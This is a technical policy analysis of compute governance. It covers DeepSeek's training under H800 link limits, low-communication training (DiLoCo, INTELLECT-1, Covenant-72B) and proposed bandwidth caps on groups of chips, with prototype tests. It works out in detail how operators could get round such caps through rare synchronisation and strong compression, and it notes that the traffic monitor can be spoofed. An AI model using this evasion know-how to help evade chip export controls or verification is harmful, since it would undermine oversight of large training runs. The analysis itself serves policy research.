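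Other differences favour DeepSeek, though its mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a model like Llama because of the extra traffic and the smaller pieces of arithmetic. Meta had to keep up to eight times as many chips in step, and its utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384. DeepSeek's chip-hours cover only the main training stage, while Meta's cover total training time and may include later stages and interruptions. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of models for predicting the performance of AI systems, lists further losses that lower utilisation figures like Meta's, including slow chips that hold up the rest, uneven workloads, pauses to save progress, and chips that slow down when they overheat.

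A fair test would train the same model on H800s and H100s, with engineers tuning it for each chip. Neither company has published such a test. Still, these figures would be hard to reconcile with a link cap that doubled the cost of training.

DeepSeek put the full cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The run took about a twelfth of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B because it needed about a twelfth of the arithmetic. Most of that saving comes from using few parameters for each token, which would reduce the cost of a run on any chip.

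### What the link limit cost

DeepSeek's later work supports the view that a bandwidth limit costs little once engineers design for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, argues that chips can hide expert traffic completely if

C ÷ B ≤ arithmetic required ÷ bytes sent.

C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is its bandwidth. For the larger V4 model, the right-hand side is 6,144 FLOP per byte, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. Adding bandwidth beyond this ratio brings diminishing returns.

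By this formula, a chip working at the H800's full 16-bit peak would need about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction, and the H800's links inside a node carry 200. At the 8-bit peak it would need about 320, but no training run sustains that speed. The network between nodes would remain the tighter constraint in a cluster like DeepSeek's, because its 50 gigabytes a second would support only about 307 trillion FLOP a second. A regulator who wanted to slow such a model by capping the links inside a node would have to set the cap well below the speed Nvidia chose for the H800.

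The formula covers only the expert layers, and the speed gains DeepSeek published with it come from running finished models. Combining communication and arithmetic in one program made that work 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips. V4 also dropped the limit on how many nodes a token could reach. DeepSeek has not said whether that limit made V3 a worse model, so the cost estimates leave out any loss of quality.

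A cap on link speed that barely slows training could still make a model slower to use, because bandwidth matters more when the model is generating answers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a network carrying 50 gigabytes a second would limit a model like V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user. Joining 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction would raise the theoretical ceiling to about 1,200.

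Those who put the cost higher point to engineering time. DeepSeek wrote its own training software and used low-level chip instructions to stop communication from interfering with arithmetic. Its $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested each idea. The 8-bit experiments alone took substantial computation. The team trained the larger of the two test models on about a trillion tokens. That model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb, training the test model took about 4% as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek-V3, and the 16-bit version trained for comparison took as much again.

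But much of this work would have been worth doing on unrestricted chips too, and its cost doesn't grow in proportion to the run. A 15% penalty on DeepSeek-V3's main training stage would have cost about $0.8 million, not enough to pay for many engineers. On a run of 10^26 FLOP costing $140 million, the same penalty would cost $21 million, so a larger developer would have far more reason to do this work. Later developers can also build on DeepSeek's work, because the company publicly released its communication and 8-bit arithmetic software.

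The total supply of chips looks like a much stronger constraint. DeepSeek designed its network to connect up to 16,384 chips through two layers of switches, without the expensive third layer that a conventional design would need at that size. Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over 2,000. They don't name the policies, and they are describing only one cluster. Still, the network could hold about eight times as many chips as DeepSeek installed, while the slowed links account for a factor of perhaps 1.2. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, 2,048 H800s would need about four and a half years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A full network of 16,384 would need about seven months if utilisation stayed the same.

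The size of DeepSeek's later runs fits this explanation. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP before post-training. That is three times the compute of the V3 run but only about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But DeepSeek may have preferred a smaller run. Despite any shortage of chips, DeepSeek judged V4 to be only three to six months behind the best models at reasoning.

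*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, by the American think tank Institute for Progress, also treats quantity as the main issue. The institute expected chips of the H100's generation to remain usable for frontier training throughout 2026 and warned about exports in "meaningful volumes".

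## DiLoCo and Covenant-72B: training over ordinary internet connections

DeepSeek worked around slow links inside each node, but its chips still exchanged data over a fast data-centre network in every training step. On a one-gigabit internet line, chips training the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would spend nearly all their time waiting to synchronise. Low-communication training removes most of that wait by training copies of a model separately for many steps between synchronisations. If it works at frontier scale, an operator could combine groups of chips connected only by slow links, and a cap on link speed would be much less effective.

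### One round of DiLoCo

The idea is older than language models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trace it to 1993, and researchers have since reinvented it under several names, including local SGD and federated averaging. In local SGD each copy of a model trains by itself for a while, and then every copy replaces its parameters with the average of them all. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, kept this structure but changed how the copies combine their work. One round goes like this:

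1. All M copies start from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each copy trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.)
3. Each copy subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones to get its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The copies exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
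5. A second, outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters.
6. Every copy takes the new shared parameters and starts the next round.

The outer optimiser is a standard method called Nesterov momentum:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past changes, μ sets how quickly old changes fade (0.9 is typical), and η sets how far to move. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the rule becomes plain averaging, which performed poorly in the 2023 experiments.

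A "copy" can be a single chip or a whole cluster. A cluster divides the model among its chips in the usual way, over fast links, and uses the slow link only for step 4.

A single exchange is as large as in ordinary training, so average traffic falls in proportion to H. The copies can reduce it further by compressing what they send, either by rounding each number to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the traffic from each copy would be:

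| Synchronisation | Size of each exchange | Average per step | Sending time per step at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 400 GB | 400 GB | 53 minutes |
| Every 30 steps, 16-bit | 400 GB | 13 GB | 1.8 minutes |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit | 400 GB | 4 GB | 32 seconds |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit | 400 GB | 0.8 GB | 6 seconds |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 100 GB | 1 GB | 8 seconds |

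Suppose the arithmetic for one step takes 10 seconds. A hundred steps then take about 17 minutes, and the 4-bit exchange takes 13 minutes. Chips that wait for the exchange are idle 44% of the time, but they lose almost no time if they keep training while the data moves, provided training still works with slightly late updates.

### Tests inside data centres

The 2023 experiments used small models, of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model synchronised every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 15 is roughly equivalent to guessing the next token from 15 equally likely options. Ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached 15.30, which is slightly worse. Both runs continued from a model that had already been trained normally for 24,000 steps, but starting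 DiLoCo from scratch changed the perplexity by only about 0.1. Douillard and colleagues compared how much data the methods exchanged, but did not compare their speeds over a real slow link.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends it in bursts, because every copy synchronises all its layers at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the copies synchronise a few layers at a time, continue training during the exchange and send 4-bit numbers. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with two copies, gave 100 steps as a typical interval, and reported quality similar to ordinary training. In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with 1 to 5 gigabits a second between sites, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. The required speed sometimes fell as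 the model grew, because larger models take longer per step, which leaves more time for each exchange.

Charles and colleagues made the most careful comparison, tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each method at each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. Their DiLoCo runs synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so a plus sign means a worse model.

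| Copies | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | Not tested |

DiLoCo with eight copies of the model did worse than ordinary training at every model size tested, although it had done better in the 2023 paper. That paper compared it with ordinary training that used a batch eight times the usual size. Ordinary training works poorly with batches that large, so the comparison probably made DiLoCo look better than it was.

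Small differences in loss can be expensive to remove. In these experiments the loss from ordinary training fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Arithmetic rose with N², because larger models also got proportionally more data. For eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.351 and 2.326, so matching ordinary training would take

k = (2.351 ÷ 2.326)^(2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ 1.25

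times as much arithmetic. At 35 million parameters the same sum gives 2.2. This k is the first factor in the cost multiple, and it clearly falls as models grow.

The gap may not keep shrinking as models grow. According to the fitted curves, training with four copies should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.3% behind, about the same as at 2.4 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for their largest models instead of tuning them, which could account for some of the gap.

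They also simulated the bandwidth that a much larger model would need. To keep chips computing 95% of the time on a 405-billion-parameter model like Meta's, ordinary training needed about 324 gigabits a second between sites. Synchronising every 100 steps cut this to 34, and every 300 steps to 13. These figures are for training without heavy compression and without overlap between training and communication. Even the lowest is well above the speed of a household connection.

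### INTELLECT-1 and Decoupled DiLoCo

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect took the method onto the internet by training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s between them. The nodes synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing. With standard averaging, that synchronisation time implies an effective speed of about 300 megabits a second for each node.

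Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has no conventionally trained counterpart, so its loss of quality is hard to measure. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven benchmarks, by 9 points on the hardest. But Llama 2 7B had about 40% more training compute and different data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) places INTELLECT-1 close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute, and judges the loss of quality modest.

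Google's researchers then turned to broken and slow chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush and colleagues let each copy of the model run at its own pace and send pieces of its parameters to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived. They used eight copies and synchronised each piece every 24 steps. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. On image benchmarks it averaged 58.8, against 58.7. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters also came close to models trained the ordinary way. The copies communicated over a data-centre network, but needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

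Better reliability could offset some of the loss of quality. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training was productive only 58% of the time, even when it could drop broken machines. Training eight separate copies of the model raised this to 88%. The method also worked on a mix of two generations of Google's chips, so an operator could combine whatever hardware it had.

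### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI and researchers at Mila, a Canadian institute, trained a much larger model, Covenant-72B, over the public internet. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

Anyone with the necessary hardware could take part, and participants were paid through a blockchain for useful work. In each round, a validator tested whether submitted updates reduced the model's error and chose up to 20 to combine. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Although they could use ordinary internet connections, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are Blackwell data-centre chips.

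The copies synchronised every 30 steps, more often than in INTELLECT-1, but with much stronger compression. The method splits an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits uncompressed at 32 bits a number, a 146-fold reduction. Most 16-bit systems start from half that size, so the reduction for them would be 73-fold.

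Covenant-72B's success with 2-bit numbers is surprising, because *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that cutting every number to 4 bits raised a model's loss by 0.09%, but cutting to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant's participants kept a record of what compression removed and added most of it to the next update, so it arrived late instead of being lost. This probably explains most of the difference between the two projects' 2-bit results.

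Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication in each round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. They give the link speeds as 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which is inconsistent with the 70 seconds. A compressed update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. At the stated speeds, a participant would need nearly two and a half minutes to upload it and another ten to download the other 19 updates, so the chips would compute for only about 62% of the time. Links about eight times as fast would roughly fit the reported 70 seconds, so the speeds may be in megabytes. Business connections can be that fast, but most home connections can't.

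The run's utilisation was much lower than 94.5%. Based on the published batch sizes, each chip did about 5×10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly a fifth of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B both reached 35%. Communication took up too little of each round to explain this gap. A fixed 20-minute computing window, short training texts and the work of fitting a large model onto eight chips may all have contributed.

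### Did it match Llama 2 70B?

Covenant's developers call the model "broadly competitive" with models of similar size from ordinary clusters, including Meta's Llama 2 70B. They tested both models on the same seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 |
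| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests and lower on five, by as much as 5 points. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and used about 8.4×10^23 FLOP. Covenant's developers came close to its results with 57% of that computation.

That doesn't mean training over the internet was efficient. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant's developers could use better-filtered text and a final training stage on instructions, mathematics and code. Better data can hide a loss from synchronising rarely. LLM360's K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster, is a closer comparison because it used only about 14% more arithmetic than Covenant-72B. Its average score was 69.3, almost the same as Covenant-72B's. But its data and training recipe were different too, so the comparison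 can rule out a very large efficiency penalty but not one of, say, 1.3 times.

A chat version of Covenant-72B beat Llama 2's chat version on 8 of 13 benchmarks, with a large lead in mathematics. This is even weaker evidence, because the developers did the extra chat training offline, not over the volunteer network.

### Where the losses come from

Between synchronisations, each copy trains on its own data, and the longer it does so, the further it drifts from the others. In the 2023 experiments, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern, but the increase was smaller for larger models and for a single copy. A frontier model might therefore tolerate longer gaps between synchronisations, which would help an operator because the largest models also have the largest updates to send. Nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

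Averaging wastes some of the copies' work even if they synchronise fairly often. Google's researchers found that the updates from different copies are almost perpendicular. If M such updates have the same length, their average is 1/√M as long, or 35% for eight copies and 12.5% for 64. The outer optimiser can scale the average back to full length, but the result still includes only a fraction of each copy's own progress.

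This loss grows with the number of copies. In the 2023 paper, going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much computing but only improved perplexity from 15.08 to 14.95. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with an eighth of the computing used by the 64 copies. The main drawback of using a single copy is that training took eight times as long.

In the Google team's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 16 copies barely changed the text score but cut the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. With plain averaging, the image score fell from 34.2 to 28.2, so better merging reduces the drop but doesn't prevent it.

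Bigger models and more data both reduce the penalty. With eight copies and 26 billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text, against 55.1 for ordinary training. With 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9, against 64.5 for ordinary training. Both differences are small enough that they may be noise.

Memory is another limit, because every node must hold a full copy of the model. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two that the optimizer adds. Douillard and colleagues point out that DiLoCo also stores the old shared parameters and the outer momentum, which makes five. At four bytes a number, the total for a model of Covenant-72B's size rises from about 870 gigabytes to 1,450. Eight B200s have about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold intermediate results. Operators can keep the extra numbers in the host computer's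 cheaper memory until the chips need them, and streaming reduced the overhead on the chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

But each node must still hold the original three numbers for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would take 12,000 gigabytes per node, the memory of at least 63 B200s. This requirement grows in proportion to the model's size, and adding more copies of the model doesn't reduce it.

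Some developers avoid the memory limit by splitting the layers of one model across internet-connected machines. Pluralis Research has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, while compressing the data that passes between layers by up to 100 times. This approach suits large models better than small ones because the arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the data passing between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

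### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet training runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B fits this estimate, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP compared with about 5×10^26. The gap in speed is larger. Covenant's run averaged about 7×10^16 useful FLOP per second, calculated from its published settings, while Epoch AI puts a frontier data centre at 3×10^20, more than 4,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's own comparison gives a gap of only 300 times because it uses a much higher figure for the speed of Covenant's network.

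Training runs over the internet have grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI calculates that their compute increased 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the largest internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, because it thinks the networks will struggle to collect enough chips. It thinks bandwidth will probably not be the obstacle.

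Epoch AI uses two comparisons to estimate how large internet training networks could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP a second, enough for a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would allow training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger if the runs also lasted longer.

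It says there is room for three to six years of growth at the current rate. However, at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the networks have been gaining on the frontier. If they reached these ceilings in 1.3 to 2.8 years while frontier runs kept growing fivefold each year, the largest internet run would still be 20 to 160 times smaller than the largest frontier run.

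The latest large runs also give less reason to project the old trend. Prime Intellect published its report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant AI published its report on Covenant-72B, which used eight times as much training compute, in March 2026. That is growth of about five times a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the old growth rate is also a weak guide because it depends heavily on how small the first projects were.

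There are good technical reasons to expect larger runs. INTELLECT-1 limited communication only by synchronising infrequently and using 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression could allow a model eight times larger and about 64 times as much training compute, and that overlapping training with communication could increase compute roughly fourfold again. Covenant's developers have since shown that stronger compression is practical by training a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1. No one has yet combined all these techniques in a single large run.

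The number of copies is much harder to extrapolate. Epoch AI takes a penalty of 1.5 times as much arithmetic for eight copies and assumes that each further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. For 10,000 copies this gives

1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. It falls to 2.7 with the penalty of 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters. There is little evidence for either number, because the largest careful comparisons used 8 or 16 copies, and the 64-copy test used a very small model.

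An operator with large clusters wouldn't need thousands of copies. By the same rule, 20 copies would require 1.4 to 1.8 times as much arithmetic, and the figure may be closer to 1.4 for a large model. Frontier developers and many governments could afford the extra computing.

Such an operator would not need volunteers either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that train one model across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's doubts about collecting enough chips apply mainly to community projects. The large companies are limited by the price of the hardware, which researchers have modelled for a frontier-scale run, and by the measured losses from rare synchronisation. Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but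 expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The companies that could attempt a frontier run this way have had little reason to while they can still build bigger data centres, but a limit on those data centres would give them a reason.

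## Groups of chips with capped outside links: the fixed-set proposal and its 2026 test

Low-communication training weakens any limit that leaves chips with an ordinary internet connection. A regulator could respond by capping bandwidth far below that level. Chips that serve a finished model to customers need to exchange little data with other chips, so a very tight cap might prevent large-scale training and still allow this work.

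In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers combining large numbers of chips to train large models. The request was part of the export rule that introduced the performance density test (Federal Register, 2023). Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, replied in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They proposed the fixed set, a group of chips with fast links only to each other. The Bureau could then exempt chips with this restriction from some of its export controls.

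### Inside and outside the group

Most versions of the proposal call the group a pod. Together, a pod's chips can hold a large model. Customers' requests and the model's answers travel as text, which takes up very little bandwidth. Pods serving different customers don't need to exchange data, but pods training one model together must synchronise their gradients.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 128 chips as an example of a pod large enough to run big models efficiently. The links between pods would carry requests and answers quickly but would make a large training run take about 100 times as long.

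A pod of 128 chips can still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about two years for DeepSeek-V3's main training stage and 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The same number of Blackwell chips would finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 25 years. A regulator would therefore have to reconsider the pod size with each generation of chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed the same kind of restriction a month after RAND, but left how much bandwidth to allow to further research. In Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024), chip industry analyst Nathan Brookwood doubted that manufacturers would cooperate, saying that Arm, Intel and AMD were competing to build the fastest chips they could. An export exemption would give manufacturers some reason to accept the restriction, because they could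 sell the restricted chips in markets otherwise closed to them.

Network equipment outside the chips could impose a similar cap sooner. Ansari considers external limits on cluster size feasible in the near term, and notes that new AI chips take years to design and even longer to replace older ones. He wrote in April 2026 that nobody had published a quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training but permit legitimate high-performance computing.

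### Training traffic and serving traffic

That was slightly too strong, because Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had calculated tentative limits in 2024. Scher later supervised a project to test the idea on real chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, begin with an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes a number, its gradient is 1.342 terabytes. In ordinary training, each node that holds a copy of the model sends and receives about that much in every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is

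2 × (1.342×10^12) ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7×10^11 bytes a second.

For serving the same model, they assume at most 10,000 tokens a second from each chip and two bytes for each token. A node of 72 chips then needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4×10^6 bytes a second.

They round these figures to 10^11 and 10^6, a 100,000-fold difference. Both estimates are rough, but even a tenfold error in each would leave plenty of room for a cap that allows serving and blocks ordinary training.

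### The test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype used two nodes with two A100s each, joined by a network link that could carry 12.5 gigabytes a second. A small program on each node counted the bytes passing over the link and reported them every 15 seconds. The researchers then compared training with several kinds of serving:

| Work | Model | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 2 to 3 GB a second |
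| DiLoCo | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB a second |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB a second |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Under 1 MB a second, with long gaps |

The training runs continued from existing models, and the Llama run lasted 400 steps. Most of the traffic figures are averages over five minutes.

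Based on these results, they suggest a default alert threshold of 1 to 10 megabits a second between nodes. An operator whose service needs more could negotiate a higher threshold. They also propose a hard cap of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second, which they say would stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. The measurements support this, since a run that needs 2 gigabytes a second would take about 2,000 times as long under the cap.

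Loading a model onto the chips broke the proposed limit, even though the work that followed was permitted. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so loading it at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or having a trusted server check the model before sending it in at full speed. Allowing any infrequent burst would be risky, because DiLoCo training also communicates in infrequent bursts. An exception for incoming data from a trusted server would be safer, because copies of a model in training must also send their updates out.

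In the DiLoCo test, the two nodes synchronised every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alert still detected the run easily, because each burst was more than a hundred times the proposed limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the mechanism "withstands" DiLoCo, but they report only that the alert caught it. They do not report a DiLoCo run under the hard cap, so the test did not measure how much the cap would slow one. At 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send, and 10 terabytes would take 116 days. The run was also short, since 100 gigabytes is enough for only about six exchanges of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers. The researchers used a basic form of DiLoCo and describe the test as a naive attempt at evasion.

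The test was too small to show how a frontier data centre would behave. Its models fitted on one or two chips, while production services may spread a model over dozens. The links inside its nodes were about 20 times slower than those in a normal training cluster. The test also left out other uses of AI chips, such as research experiments and weather simulation.

The program that counted the traffic ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The program covered only the main network connection and the links inside each node. Sampling every 15 seconds can miss short bursts, although a second alert counts the total over an hour. A hard cap does not depend on sampling, but it still has to cover every connection and run on equipment the operator cannot alter.

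### When exchanges are rare and small

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that fixed sets will lose much of their value as distributed training improves. It cites Google DeepMind research that reduced communication about a hundredfold. That reduction alone would still leave training with about a thousand times as much traffic as serving. Combining rare synchronisation with strong compression is the larger threat to fixed sets.

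The 8-billion-parameter model from the test takes up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so one synchronisation at 1 megabyte a second takes 4.4 hours. If the copies compute for 20 minutes between synchronisations, as they did in the Covenant-72B run, they spend only 7% of the time computing, and training takes 14 times as long as it would without the waits.

Shrinking the 16 gigabytes 146-fold would cut the exchange to just under two minutes. Covenant's method, which shrinks 16-bit numbers only 73-fold, would take a little under four minutes. The copies would then spend 85% of the time computing, and the cost multiple would be about 1.2 before any loss of quality. To make this run take 100 times as long, the regulator would have to set the cap below 2 kilobytes a second, which is less than the roughly 10 kilobytes a second that the prototype used just to answer in text.

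No cap on bandwidth alone can therefore permit serving and still prevent two nodes from training a small model together. Larger models are harder to train under a cap, because the size of the updates grows with the number of parameters. Adding nodes also increases the traffic if each node downloads every other node's update, as participants did in Covenant's run:

| Model and number of nodes | Compression | Data each node receives | Time at 1 MB a second |
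|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 nodes | None | 16 GB | 4.4 hours |
| 8 billion, 2 nodes | 73-fold | 0.22 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 8 billion, 20 nodes | 73-fold | 4.2 GB | 69 minutes |
| 671 billion, 2 nodes | None | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days |
| 671 billion, 2 nodes | 73-fold | 18 GB | 5.1 hours |
| 671 billion, 20 nodes | 73-fold | 349 GB | 4 days |

Suppose nodes training the 671-billion-parameter model take ten seconds per step and synchronise every 500 steps, so they compute for about 1.4 hours between exchanges. With two nodes, training takes 4.7 times as long as it would without the cap, and with 20 nodes it takes about 70 times as long. A central server could help the larger group by merging the updates before sending them back. But it could not compress the merged update as much without losing information, because each node's update contains a different selection of changes.

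These figures assume that compression this strong works with 500 steps between exchanges. Covenant's developers synchronised every 30 steps. At that interval, even two nodes would take about 60 times as long under the cap. How much the cap slows the operator therefore depends heavily on combining strong compression with infrequent exchanges, which nobody has tested on a model of this size.

A frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days needs about 161 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If each rack is a pod, 161 pods have to exchange training updates, and a tight cap would probably make that very expensive with today's published methods. The cap gives much less protection against a smaller run on a handful of pods.

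How well the cap works also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating rollouts, which look like permitted inference. LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters, so the chips have much less to synchronise. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both to future work and accept that a cap may not work against them.

### Limits at the tray and the rack

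Researchers at Amodo built another link limiter in 2026. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it works at the level of a tray, one of the shelves in a server rack that hold the chips. It uses data processing units, programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic, so the limit runs on separate equipment instead of in software on the main processors. Someone still has to ensure that the operator cannot bypass it.

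Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design, which the company has not yet built. Each pod would be a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, enough to serve a model with six trillion parameters, the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A device at the edge of the pod would limit its traffic to 1 gigabit a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 125 megabytes a second, 125 times the prototype's hard cap.

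Lucid Computing set the cap by estimating how much traffic a busy pod would need. Incoming text requires 5 to 6 megabytes a second, including the extra data that web connections add. Requests with many images could raise this to 30 to 60 megabytes a second. The proposed cap is about twice the upper figure, so it should not slow a lawful service. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would keep even a text service on a pod this size below full speed.

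The cap is so generous that the design also has to rely on other restrictions. Pods could not contact each other directly. A router would send each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so an operator could not reliably send data from one pod to a specific other pod. Inspectors would also check the machines for hidden network equipment, including wireless devices.

Lucid Computing tests the design against a training run for a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters. At eight bytes a parameter, training needs 480 terabytes of memory. A pod has 13.5 terabytes in its chips, or 30.5 if the operator also uses the slower memory attached to its other processors. One copy of the model would therefore need at least 36 pods using only the chips' memory, or at least 16 using both kinds.

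DiLoCo would not solve this problem, because the parts of each copy would have to communicate over the capped links for every token. Lucid Computing estimates the cost with

cost multiple ≥ T × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β).

T is the number of tokens each pod could process per second in unrestricted training, about 12,000. S is the number of pods that share one copy. Each token's results cross S − 1 boundaries on the way forward, and the corrections cross them again on the way back. The amount sent at each crossing is b, about 33 kilobytes, and β is the cap of 125 megabytes per second. The last term, f, is the share of pods that can use any given message. With 16 pods to a copy, only one pod in 16 holds the right layers, so f is 1/16 and most messages reach pods that can't use them.

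The resulting multiple is about 1,500. If the operator could compress the data fourfold, it would fall to about 370, close to Lucid Computing's lower bound of 350. At a multiple of 370, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 26 billion chip-hours and cost $50 billion to $100 billion at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. Ten thousand racks would need about four years to finish the run.

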